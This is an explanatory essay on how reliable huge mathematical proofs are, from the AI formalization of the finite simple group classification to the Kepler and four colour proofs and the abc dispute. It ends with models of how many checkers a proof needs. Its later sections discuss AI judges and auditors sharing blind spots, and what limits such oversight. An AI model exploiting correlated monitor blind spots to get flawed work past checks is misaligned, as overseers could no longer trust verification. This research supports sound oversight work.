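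The agents recorded hundreds of anomalies. Axiom describes most of them as minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and forgotten conditions, but singles out 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that it had to resolve. 虎嗅网 calls all 34 major logical deviations, while 机器之心 says that they range from slips of the pen and omitted conditions to problems that required a new derivation. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, notes that the 34 include published statements for which the agents found counterexamples. Some of the 34 were therefore probably false statements, and others were probably flaws in how an author stated or proved something true.

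One of the false statements was a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's work on the quasithin groups, which had closed the largest gap. The lemma asserted that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a counterexample, the group SL₂(5) of 120 matrices, for which one quantity is 1 but the equation requires 2. Weakening the equation to an inequality made the lemma true. But a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover more situations and then rework the affected cases.

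If the 34 deviations are spread over 15,000 pages, there was about one for every 440 pages. At most one article in fifteen contained one. If they were scattered evenly, a 200-page paper from the classification would have had a little more than one chance in three of containing at least one.

These figures cover only what was left after decades of human checking. They don't include the quasithin gap or the missing covers of M22, which people had already found, or any errors that authors and referees removed before publication. So they can't show how many errors the group theorists originally made, or what share human readers caught. Working that out would require a list of all the errors that people had found and repaired since the 1950s.

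The page count is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the 15,000 pages the agents needed. Cureton and colleagues' initial plan drew on 139 works, far fewer than the 500 or more articles in the original proof, but the final count was 715 sources. If only 5,000 of the original pages were needed, the rate would be about one deviation per 150 pages.

The agents may also have missed errors, because they had to prove each result but didn't have to follow the printed proof. If an agent found its own argument for a true lemma, a mistake in the printed argument might have gone unnoticed. Axiom also reused about 1.2 million lines of Lean from an earlier project, Qiuzhen-CFSG, and the 34 may not include problems already resolved there. Axiom itself judged which errors were "noteworthy". It has said it will release its full list of errata, in consultation with several of the group theorists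 on whose work the proof rests, and other mathematicians will then be able to sort the errors themselves.

*FormaTheoria* (2026), a smaller check from the same year, offers a rough comparison. It presents formal proofs of several early theorems from the classification, including the odd order theorem. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that its team, mostly at Tsinghua University, worked through 1,037 pages in fifteen books and papers. Besides wrong symbols and subscripts, the team found conflicting definitions in two classic texts and corrected a long-standing omission. If those count as two noteworthy problems, the rate is about one per 520 pages. Two problems are too few to confirm Axiom's rate, and the team may well have used a different standard for what to report. Still, the result gives no sign that these older, more heavily studied texts were free of such errors.

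Human readers do find errors of this kind when they have somewhere to report them. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) thanks eighteen people, including Thompson, for finding errors in the second-generation books. The articles of the original proof seem never to have had a shared list like this, so a reader who found a mistake in one had no easy way to warn everyone who relied on the result.

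### Which kinds of failure were they?

The invented proof about n³ − n could fail because of an error inside a part, a missing case, parts that didn't fit together, or a correct answer to the wrong question. Most of the gaps in the real proof combined two of these problems.

Mason's manuscript left cases unproved, although the quasithin groups were on every plan of the proof. The mistake was in the record of which parts were finished, so checking only that the plan covered every possible group would not have revealed it. In the invented proof, the equivalent would be a checker who has read half of the assigned case, n = 3k + 2, but is on the author's list as having approved it. To catch this, someone has to ask for the finished argument. Aschbacher and Smith's predecessors apparently relied instead on an announcement for most of the 1980s.

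The wrong multiplier of M22 was an error in one part of the proof that led to a missing case in another. A checker of Burgoyne and Fong's calculation could have caught the error, but a checker of the later work on centralizers could have examined every case presented and found no fault. To notice the missing case, the second checker would have had to recalculate the multiplier, which everyone else was taking from the literature. Adding more checkers who used the same published number would not have helped, so this is a clear example of a correlated miss.

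Walter's closure claim was an error inside one part, and a careful reader of that part had everything needed to find it. The false equation in the quasithin volumes also began as an error inside one part, but repairing it created a mismatch between parts, because the corrected lemma gave only an inequality where a later argument relied on an equation. Any repair to a divided proof can cause this problem, so somebody also has to check whatever depends on the repaired part. The conflicting definitions that the Tsinghua team found are another mismatch between parts, which is especially awkward because each text can be correct by its own definition.

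No one has reported a wrong-question failure in the classification. This may be because its conclusion is short compared with its proof, and mathematicians have used the list of groups constantly since about 1980. Far more people would have noticed an error in the wording of the final theorem than an error on page 150 of a paper about one kind of centralizer.

People and the computer check also found different kinds of gaps. People noticed omissions, namely the unfinished manuscript and the missing covers of M22. The computer check found false statements inside published arguments. This fits a proof whose strategy a few people knew well but which nobody had read in full. However, the pattern rests on very few cases, and earlier readers also corrected many false steps without leaving a public record.

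### Why was the theorem true anyway?

None of these gaps concealed a new simple group. Together they count as one success rather than 34 or more, because if the classification is true, no error in its proof can have been fatal, in the sense of making the conclusion false. The one observation is that mathematicians accepted a theorem on an incomplete proof and turned out to be right.

One explanation is that the experts had a good sense of which groups exist. Solomon writes that they often predicted sporadic groups several years before anyone confirmed them. They predicted the Monster, for example, in 1973, and Robert Griess constructed it in 1980. In such cases they had worked out so many mutually consistent properties of a group that they believed it existed before they had a proof.

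Group theorists sometimes believed in a group even after they had "proved" that it was impossible. Mark Ronan's *The Classification of the finite simple groups* quotes an account that John Conway wrote in about 1980. Conway and David Wales were trying to construct the Rudvalis group, now known to be one of the 26 sporadic groups, when they ran into a contradiction. They condensed it onto one side of a sheet of paper and studied it for several days without finding the mistake. Convinced that the group existed, they put the sheet aside and constructed the group by a method that avoided the contradiction. Another group theorist later told Conway that he had also disproved the group's existence, assuming only that it contained a certain subgroup, which it does contain.

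Conway said that quite a large number of the groups had been constructed "after somebody had already proved them impossible". He worried that another group might have been wrongly ruled out by "someone who had no overwhelming conviction that it existed", in which case nobody would have gone back to look for the mistake.

This worry concerned the weakest point in the proof. Much of the classification consists of assuming that a group has a certain structure and deriving a contradiction. Ronan explains that mathematicians writing papers like the quasithin manuscript usually wanted to close a case off, and a contradiction settled the matter for them. Mathematicians were therefore likely to scrutinize a false contradiction closely only if they expected the group to exist. The known examples can't show how often false contradictions occurred, because they all concern groups that somebody later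 constructed. If somebody had wrongly ruled out a group that nobody else was looking for, the error would have gone unnoticed.

The group theorists also generally hoped that there were no more groups to find. Conway remarked that "optimism" among people working on the classification usually meant believing this, since a new group was an obstacle to finishing. He thought simple groups beautiful and would have liked more of them. After the announcement, the experts' reputations were also at stake. In Plus' *Rewriting enormous theorem*, Solomon says that many of them would be somewhat embarrassed if someone discovered a new finite simple group, because they claim to be able to prove that they know them all.

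The experts' sense of the subject was much more reliable for the overall result than for the individual statements from which they derived it. Walter's closure claim fails for a standard group that any specialist could have written down, and the equation in the quasithin volumes fails for a group of 120 matrices. If group theorists had routinely tried each lemma on small familiar examples, they would probably have caught at least the second error.

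There are two better explanations than pure luck. First, an attempt to prove that a case contains no new group is also a search for one. Several sporadic groups turned up this way, when someone working through the possible centralizers found one that led to an unknown group. Mason's 800 pages recorded a long search by a capable mathematician, who would have had many chances to run into a new quasithin group if one had existed. His search was good evidence that none existed, but not a proof, because he could have missed one by deriving a false contradiction or stopping before he reached the right case.

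Second, many of the intermediate results claimed more than the proof needed. The classification did not need Walter's closure claim, and with some extra work it could use an inequality in place of the false equation. Group theorists had also developed several methods for similar problems, so when one route failed they could often find another. For the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the original methods already contained a shorter route. A proof in which each result claimed only what was needed, and had only one use and one possible derivation, would have been much easier to break.

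Together these explanations account fairly well for why the theorem survived where someone had searched hard and alternative methods existed. They are less reassuring about an unfamiliar group of the kind Conway had in mind, which a single author might have mistakenly ruled out in a few lines while proving something else. Aschbacher and Smith's new proof removed that possibility for the quasithin groups, except where their own volumes contain errors. For the rest of the original proof, the possibility remained until October 2026, when the agents had to derive again in Lean every contradiction used to rule out a group.

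## Have other large or hard-to-check proofs held up as well?

One theorem that held up through decades of incomplete checking is weak evidence of how often such theorems hold up. The group theorists may have been unusually good, or lucky. Mathematicians have struggled to check several other well-known results. Some held up, some were false, and experts still disagree about one.

### Two proofs that needed a computer

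In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Hales showed that any denser packing must contain a cluster of balls whose layout matches one of about 5,000 diagrams, and a computer ruled out each diagram. The proof would fail if a diagram was missing from the list or if the computer had wrongly ruled one out.

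The *Annals of Mathematics* sent Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". In 2005 the journal published the part meant for human readers anyway. The referees were right about the theorem, but one success can't show whether 99% was the right figure, because a panel that should have said 80% would usually have been right too.

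Hales wanted certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof with proof assistants. In *Flyspeck I: Tame Graphs* (2006), Nipkow, Bauer and Schultz confirmed that Hales's list of diagrams was complete. They also cut it from 5,128 diagrams to 2,771, because Hales had included more than he needed. In 2010 Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which invalidated it, and in August 2014 the team completed the formal proof. Hales had redesigned much of the argument by then, so Flyspeck confirms the theorem but not every line of the 1998 proof.

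According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error that invalidated it. Kempe's paper was only a few pages long, so checkers can miss serious errors even in short proofs.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a much longer proof in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours, took a smallest such map, and derived a contradiction. They first showed that this map must contain at least one pattern from a list of well over a thousand. They then showed that a map containing any of these patterns can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. A computer did the second step, while Appel and Haken worked out most of the list by hand.

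The errors found in Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem were in the part done by hand, though critics had worried mainly about the computer. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of the handwork for his master's thesis in 1981 and found one significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book, along with several errors that other readers had found. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas started to check the proof, soon gave up, and worked out their own version with the same strategy and only 633 patterns. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof based on their version in 2005. By then the theorem had stood for 29 years, though nobody seems to have independently checked the whole 1976 proof.

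### Errors in theories that other people use

In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a roughly 60-year-old proof while translating background material for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The news summary "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof" (Wheeler, 2024) reports that the repair was quick. The proof belonged to the theory of divided powers, which supplies something that behaves like xⁿ/n! in number systems where division by n! is impossible. Number theorists depend on this theory through crystalline cohomology, a tool they have used since the 1970s. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project, wrote in December 2024 that he had expected the result to survive, because people had used crystalline cohomology so heavily that a real problem would have shown up long before.

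Buzzard's argument about the theory's conclusions was good, but heavy use of the theory had not exposed the faulty step in the proof.

A paper by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, held up less well. In his 2014 essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, he recalls that several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work from 1993 on. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on it while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step, and Voevodsky realised that a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save it as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for every application. Voevodsky concluded that when a trusted author writes a technical argument that resembles correct ones, it "is hardly ever checked in detail".

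The Stacks Project is an attempt to make errors in a shared theory easier to find. Johan de Jong started it in 2005 as an introduction to one topic in algebraic geometry, and hundreds of contributors have since expanded it to about 7,500 pages. As Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) explains, every theorem must have a proof, and every step must cite the earlier results it depends on by their permanent four-character tags. These citations form a dependency graph, which the classification lacked. If someone corrects a lemma, anyone can look up which later results use it. The project depends on corrections, according to Columbia News.

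In November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the whole text, about 16 million lines long. This is strong evidence that the theory is sound. It is less useful for estimating how many errors the text contained, because readers had already been correcting it for two decades. An AI agent that came across a slightly false lemma could also have proved a corrected version instead. To find such changes, somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the originals. Axiom keeps the code that people have compared separate from the AI-written code that they haven't, and invites volunteers to move results from the second group to the first.

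### Results that turned out to be false

In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov claimed to have proved that a fairly simple kind of algebraic system could record, for every space, the features that continuous deformation leaves unchanged. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that this kind of system fails even for the surface of an ordinary ball.

Voevodsky went on believing his theorem until the autumn of 2013. In the 2014 essay he explains why the matter stayed unresolved for fifteen years. Simpson had a counterexample to the conclusion but couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, so the mistake could have been his. Voevodsky and Kapranov had also considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but since both men had strong reputations by then, nobody pressed them.

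The counterexample PSL₂(49) in the classification refuted one precisely stated claim inside Walter's proof, so it showed immediately where the proof had gone wrong. Simpson's counterexample refuted only the final theorem, so someone would still have had to go through the proof to find the false step, and the two people who knew the proof best thought there wasn't one.

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Italian mathematicians Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led the world in algebraic geometry, the study of curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Their school got into difficulty because they often argued from geometric intuition about what happens in a typical case, and their standard of proof loosened over time. Most of the early results were right, including Enriques' classification of surfaces, which Kunihiko Kodaira and others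 later reproved by modern methods.

Two of Severi's later claims were false. In 1934 he claimed that a certain way of grouping sets of points on a surface always needs only finitely many parameters. David Mumford showed in 1968 that this is false for a large class of surfaces. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface defined by an equation of degree 6 can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 in 1996.

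The Italian geometers read and built on one another's work, but readers who accepted the same kind of intuitive argument as the author tended to overlook the same exceptions, so their misses were correlated across the whole field. While writing a 1935 book on the school's methods, Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, became convinced that the subject needed new foundations. He, André Weil and others spent the following decades building them, largely out of algebra. Geometers could not reliably sort the true results from the false ones until those foundations were in place.

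### A proof on which the experts never agreed

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r = 30, which is less than c. The conjecture is that such cases are rare in a precise sense: for any fixed ε > 0, however small, c is greater than r^(1+ε) for only finitely many such triples.

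Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proposed proof in 2012. Its four papers run to more than 500 pages and use inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely on his own. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week discussing it with him in March 2018. They concluded that Corollary 3.12 in the third paper does not follow from what comes before it, and that no small change would fix the argument.

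The dispute is about when two copies of the same mathematical object may count as one. Scholze and Stix argue that the copies can safely be identified, and that Mochizuki's key inequality is then useless. Mochizuki insists that the copies must stay separate. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) treats identifying them as one of his critics' "mathematical misunderstandings". A Kyoto journal published the four papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit argues in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still believes the proof.

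Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that the distinct copies do exist but that one of Mochizuki's main theorems is too weak to produce them in the form the proof needs. Joshi offers his own theory to fill the gap, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted it.

Mochizuki has since turned to Lean, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a progress report from April, presents first steps and "skeletal" code for the passage that leads to Corollary 3.12. A finished formal proof would settle whether the corollary follows from the definitions in the code. Until one exists, the proposed proof has about the same standing as it did in 2018, with a few committed supporters and little acceptance elsewhere. Another proof of the abc conjecture wouldn't change that, since the conjecture can be true even if Mochizuki's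 argument is invalid.

More partial checkers would have helped little here, because the disputed step is already known and the people who have studied it most closely disagree about what its terms mean.

### How often are ordinary papers wrong?

These cases are all famous, and most papers get much less attention. The largest attempt to check ordinary papers is Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, released on GitHub in early December 2026, in which the company's Gemini 4 model rewrote published papers and preprints in Lean. Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, counts 27,939 papers, of which 1,109, or 4.0%, have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% in mathematics (about 300 papers) and 5.9% in computer science (about 800). A Czech report, miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives a smaller total of 25,031 papers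 but a similar share of refutations. It adds that 75% of the papers have lesser remarks, such as differences in wording.

A refutation in this collection means that the AI wrote some version of a paper's claim in Lean and proved that version false. Sometimes the fault is slight. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) describes a paper on Bayesian learning that assumed a loss function always reaches its minimum. Gemini supplied a loss function that falls towards 0 but never reaches it. The gap affected several theorems, but adding the missing condition repaired them. Whether these theorems count as false depends partly on what readers in that field take for granted.

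Other reports look more serious. The Czech article describes a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in which certain averages are supposed to approach 1. In Gemini's counterexample, their real part stays at one half. Gemini proposed a different argument to repair this claim, but it also reported other problems in the paper that it could not fix. A paper from ICALP 2026, a refereed computer science conference, adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. According to Gemini's report, the rule already follows from the existing ones, so it adds no power. This undermines three claims, and the report offers no repair.

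The 4% figure could be too high. Google DeepMind warns that checking whether the Lean statements are faithful to the papers still requires "human verification". Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains that an apparent error may come from an unstated convention or a bad translation. The AI may also have worked from an early preprint whose authors later corrected it. According to 新智元, other AI agents reviewed the entries, and nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors.

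The figure could also be too low. A false theorem goes uncounted if Gemini added the missing condition without noting it, or recorded the problem as a minor difference. Where a paper relied on an earlier result that nobody had formalized, Gemini often took that result as an axiom, so an error there would go unnoticed. The collection contains only complete proofs, so if Google left out papers that Gemini couldn't finish, it may have left out some of those with the worst gaps. At least one author has confirmed a faulty step that Gemini found in the proof of a lemma and that the referees had missed. The lemma was true and the fix was easy, so errors like this can occur even when no result is refuted.

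An AI system's count of errors can be far less reliable than this when no proof assistant is involved. In November 2026 a widely shared post reported 872 major errors in astrophysics papers, found with Claude Opus 5.5. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that only 659 papers had received a detailed check, and that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them. The first supposed error was a claim that simulations match observations, which Torrey thought a little generous but supported by evidence. Gemini's refutations at least include a counterexample that Lean has accepted, so the main thing left to check is whether it refutes the paper's claim or a mistranslation of it.

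In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, and called this normal for research mathematics. If these were 17 different manuscripts, they made up 2.4% of the release. Xena attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers came with Lean code, whereas about 45% of the release did. The true error rate is probably higher, because few people can have read much of the 55% without Lean code in four days.

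None of these percentages can be compared directly with the classification's rate of at most one noteworthy deviation per fifteen articles. Axiom counted faults anywhere in a paper, while Google's 2.1% covers only main results. A paper can easily contain a false lemma and still have a true main theorem, as the quasithin volumes did.

### What did the successful cases have in common?

Careful refereeing doesn't clearly separate the proofs that held up from those that didn't. A panel of twelve refereed the proof of Kepler's conjecture, but several seminars went through Voevodsky's false lemma without noticing the error. The theory built on that lemma still survived.

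How widely mathematicians reuse a result explains more about whether it holds up. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and absorbed it into their own work. They fear that large numbers of AI-written proofs will exhaust the limited human attention this takes. The cases above support part of their argument. When many people apply a theory to new problems, a false conclusion is likely to contradict something eventually. Divided powers and Voevodsky's later theory were both tested this way, and both needed only a repair. His theorem with Kapranov never got the same test after 1998, because others avoided it.

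But use by others is a poor way of finding faulty proofs, as both of those repairs show. It also works badly if all the users think alike. Severi's colleagues built on his results, and the errors accumulated. Mathematicians also prefer to use results they already trust, so heavily used theorems might hold up better even if using them did not help expose errors.

A second proof of the same result is stronger evidence that the result is true. The four colour theorem has a later proof with a much shorter list of patterns, and Enriques' classification of surfaces has modern proofs built on different foundations. The two four-colour proofs share a strategy, though, so a flaw in that strategy would have affected both. Gonthier's formal proof later ruled this out.

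It also matters whether authors and critics agree on what would settle a dispute. Hales agreed with his referees that they could not vouch for the calculations, and a formal check supplied what was missing. Schmidt could report an error in the four-colour proof, and Appel and Haken could correct it, because both sides knew what the list of patterns had to achieve. In the abc dispute, the two sides can't agree on whether the proof of Corollary 3.12 has a gap. The Italian geometers often agreed that an argument was convincing, but their shared standard was too loose for their agreement to be strong evidence that the argument was correct.

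### Why these cases can't give a survival rate

More of the results held than failed, but that count depends heavily on how the cases became famous. Hales worked on Flyspeck for eleven years because he was confident the theorem was true. Few people would put that much work into formalizing a result they expected to be false, so a list of large formal proofs is bound to consist mostly of successes.

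Counting theorems instead of proofs also hides failed proofs. Wu-Yi Hsiang published a proof of Kepler's conjecture in 1993, before Hales, but specialists rejected it as incomplete. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem failed, and so did Peter Guthrie Tait's, which stood from 1880 to 1891. Both theorems count as successes because somebody eventually proved them. But to judge how far to trust a proof that experts have just accepted, we should count Kempe's and Tait's as failures, although their conclusion was true.

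Many of these conclusions were also likely to be true before anyone checked a proof. People had been colouring maps and stacking balls for a long time without finding an exception. An accepted proof of such a statement can be badly wrong and still reach the right answer. Neither the theorem of Voevodsky and Kapranov nor Severi's bound of 52 nodes had a comparable record.

The failures are also a biased sample, since they include only errors that someone found. Barth found his surface with 65 nodes half a century after Severi's claim. In a less active field, nobody might ever find the counterexample to a false theorem, and the theorem would then appear in neither group.

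Google's collection comes closer to a fair sample, because most of its papers are not famous. But Noles reports that 94% of them date from 2020 or later, so hardly any have been through the decades of use that tested the older theories. A better estimate would need specialists to examine a few hundred papers, picked at random from both the flagged and the unflagged ones, and decide in each case whether the authors had really made a mistake.

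## How reliable must each check be for the whole to be trusted?

Suppose a conclusion rests on n parts, and each part still has probability p of containing a fatal error after checking. If errors in different parts are independent, the probability that every part is free of fatal errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The classification has roughly 500 articles. With n = 500, if each part is 99% reliable, the whole is free of fatal errors less than 1% of the time, and raising each part's reliability to 99.9% increases this only to 61%. For 95% confidence in the whole, p has to be about 0.0001, or one part in 10,000.

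No single checker is likely to be that reliable, so each part needs several. Let e be the probability that a part contains a fatal error before checking, and let m be the probability that a checker misses it. If k checkers miss errors independently of one another, the probability that a part has a fatal error they all miss is p = e × mᵏ. The table uses e = 0.07 and m = 0.3.

| Checkers per part | p | Chance that all 500 parts are free of fatal errors |
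|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.0063 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.00057 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 97% |

Both inputs are illustrative, and the value of m is a guess. The value of e is close to the rate of noteworthy deviations per article that the computer check found in the classification, but none of those deviations was fatal, and all of them had remained after decades of reading.

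With these inputs, it takes six checkers per part, or 3,000 readings in all, to pass 95%. The best case for partial checkers is that many mediocre readings add up to a very reliable whole, because each one removes 70% of the errors that the others left.

It may help to count errors instead of multiplying probabilities. Together, the 500 parts start with 35 fatal errors on average, and the checkers have to bring that average down to about 0.05. Cutting the same work into 5,000 smaller parts wouldn't by itself make this harder if the average total stayed at 35. However, the calculation covers only errors that someone checking a single part could find. Missing cases and parts that don't fit together would add to the total.

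### Errors that no checker sees

If a share c of the fatal errors is invisible to every checker, then p = e × (c + (1 − c)mᵏ), which cannot fall below e × c however many checkers there are. In the example, c has to be under about 0.0015, or one fatal error in 680. The chance that the whole is safe is at most 70% if 1% of the fatal errors are invisible, and at most 17% if 5% are.

Backup components in a machine can fail together, and reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the idea to AI systems that audit other AI systems and find a similar lower limit on failures. If the auditors and the audited system share a component, such as the underlying model, adding auditors does not help catch the faults that this component causes all of them to miss.

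Real errors vary in how hard they are to catch. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each error its own chance of slipping past a checker. The errors that survive the first check are mostly the hard ones, so the second checker misses a larger share than the first, and the third a larger share still. In Han's main example, checkers miss 30% of errors on average, and two checkers' verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. The first checker misses 30% of the errors, the second misses 51% of those that remain, and the sixth misses 78% of those that reach it. After six checks, 3.8% of the errors are left, compared with 0.07% if the checks were independent.

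Applying Han's formula to the 500-part example lowers the chance that the whole is safe from 97% to 26%. Getting back to 95% would take about 50 checkers per part. Han tested the method only on simulated data, so the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, as is the value of 0.3 for m. But whatever the exact numbers, adding checkers brings diminishing returns whenever some errors are harder to see than others, which must be true of nearly any real work.

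The floor is also hard to measure. Han shows that two verdicts on each of many known errors are enough to estimate the correlation. But with five verdicts per error, it is nearly impossible to tell errors that checkers always miss from errors that they miss 97% of the time. An organisation could test its checkers with planted errors, but to be 95% confident that c is below 0.0015, it would need them to find every one of about 2,000. Even then, the planted errors might be easier to see than accidental ones. A list of errors that human readers have corrected doesn't help to measure the floor, since somebody must have seen each of them.

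### Where shared misses come from

Shared training is one cause of checkers failing together, and the classic evidence comes from software. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 students at two universities who had each written a program to decide whether a set of radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. The students worked separately from the same specification. Each program ran on a million random tests, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

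About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one student handled only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Writing a program differs from checking one, but a student who thought comparing cosines was safe would probably have approved another student's program that did it.

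In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages tested.

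Checkers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same reference. Everyone who took the size of M22's multiplier from the same paper was bound to overlook the same two covers, whatever their training. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that anyone who sees only the checkers' reports cannot distinguish several independent confirmations from copies of a single one. Whoever collects the approvals therefore has to ask what each checker relied on.

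A third cause is belief in the conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed 106 freelancers an AI system's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers knew the system was usually but not always right, and they had about twenty minutes per question to research the answer online. Afterwards they were more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. They got 73% to 74% of the questions right, while the system got 75%. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers scored 73% on average, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. That group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests that seeing the answer first can make a good checker less independent.

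In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people, some participants read the AI system's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the others when the system was wrong, though not overall. This is an easy way to weaken a shared belief, and group theorists could have tried something similar. A checker who had to argue for the existence of a group that the proof ruled out might have looked harder at the contradiction used to rule it out.

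### Are AI checkers independent of each other?

AI checkers are cheap enough to run 50 on each part, but whether that would help depends on how much their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. In this test φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

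All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Each model was wrong on about 325 pairs on average, so if one model had written the answers and the other eight had checked them, up to 16% of the first model's errors would have got past every checker. That is about a hundred times the limit of 0.0015 in the example. The comparison is rough. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't always mistaken, and two models can both be wrong while giving different answers. But correcting for these problems seems unlikely to account for a factor of a hundred.

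*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten open-weight models together gave only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the developer, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. The problem may grow as models improve. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), more capable models make more similar mistakes, and AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them.

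Disagreement between models can be useful even where their agreement proves little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Correct answers lost the vote because most of the models had made the same mistake. A person who investigated every disagreement would nearly always have had a correct answer to choose from, but would still have had to recognise it.

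Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turned disagreement between models into a score. One model answers a question, a second model reads the answer, and the score measures how improbable the first model's words are according to the second. They tested this with seven small open models from five families, on exam questions, trivia and school mathematics. They compared the score with the first model's own uncertainty by calculating how often each was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. On the exam questions, the disagreement score reached 0.73 and the first model's uncertainty reached 0.59. On the mathematics problems, the figures were closer, at 0.62 and 0.58.

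On the exam questions, a second model of the same size but from another family worked as well as a much stronger one, which suggests that variety can matter more than ability. The method failed when the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge. For one pair of models on the trivia questions, the score was 0.42, so wrong answers looked slightly less suspicious than right ones. Even a score of 0.73 is good enough only for deciding what to examine first. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

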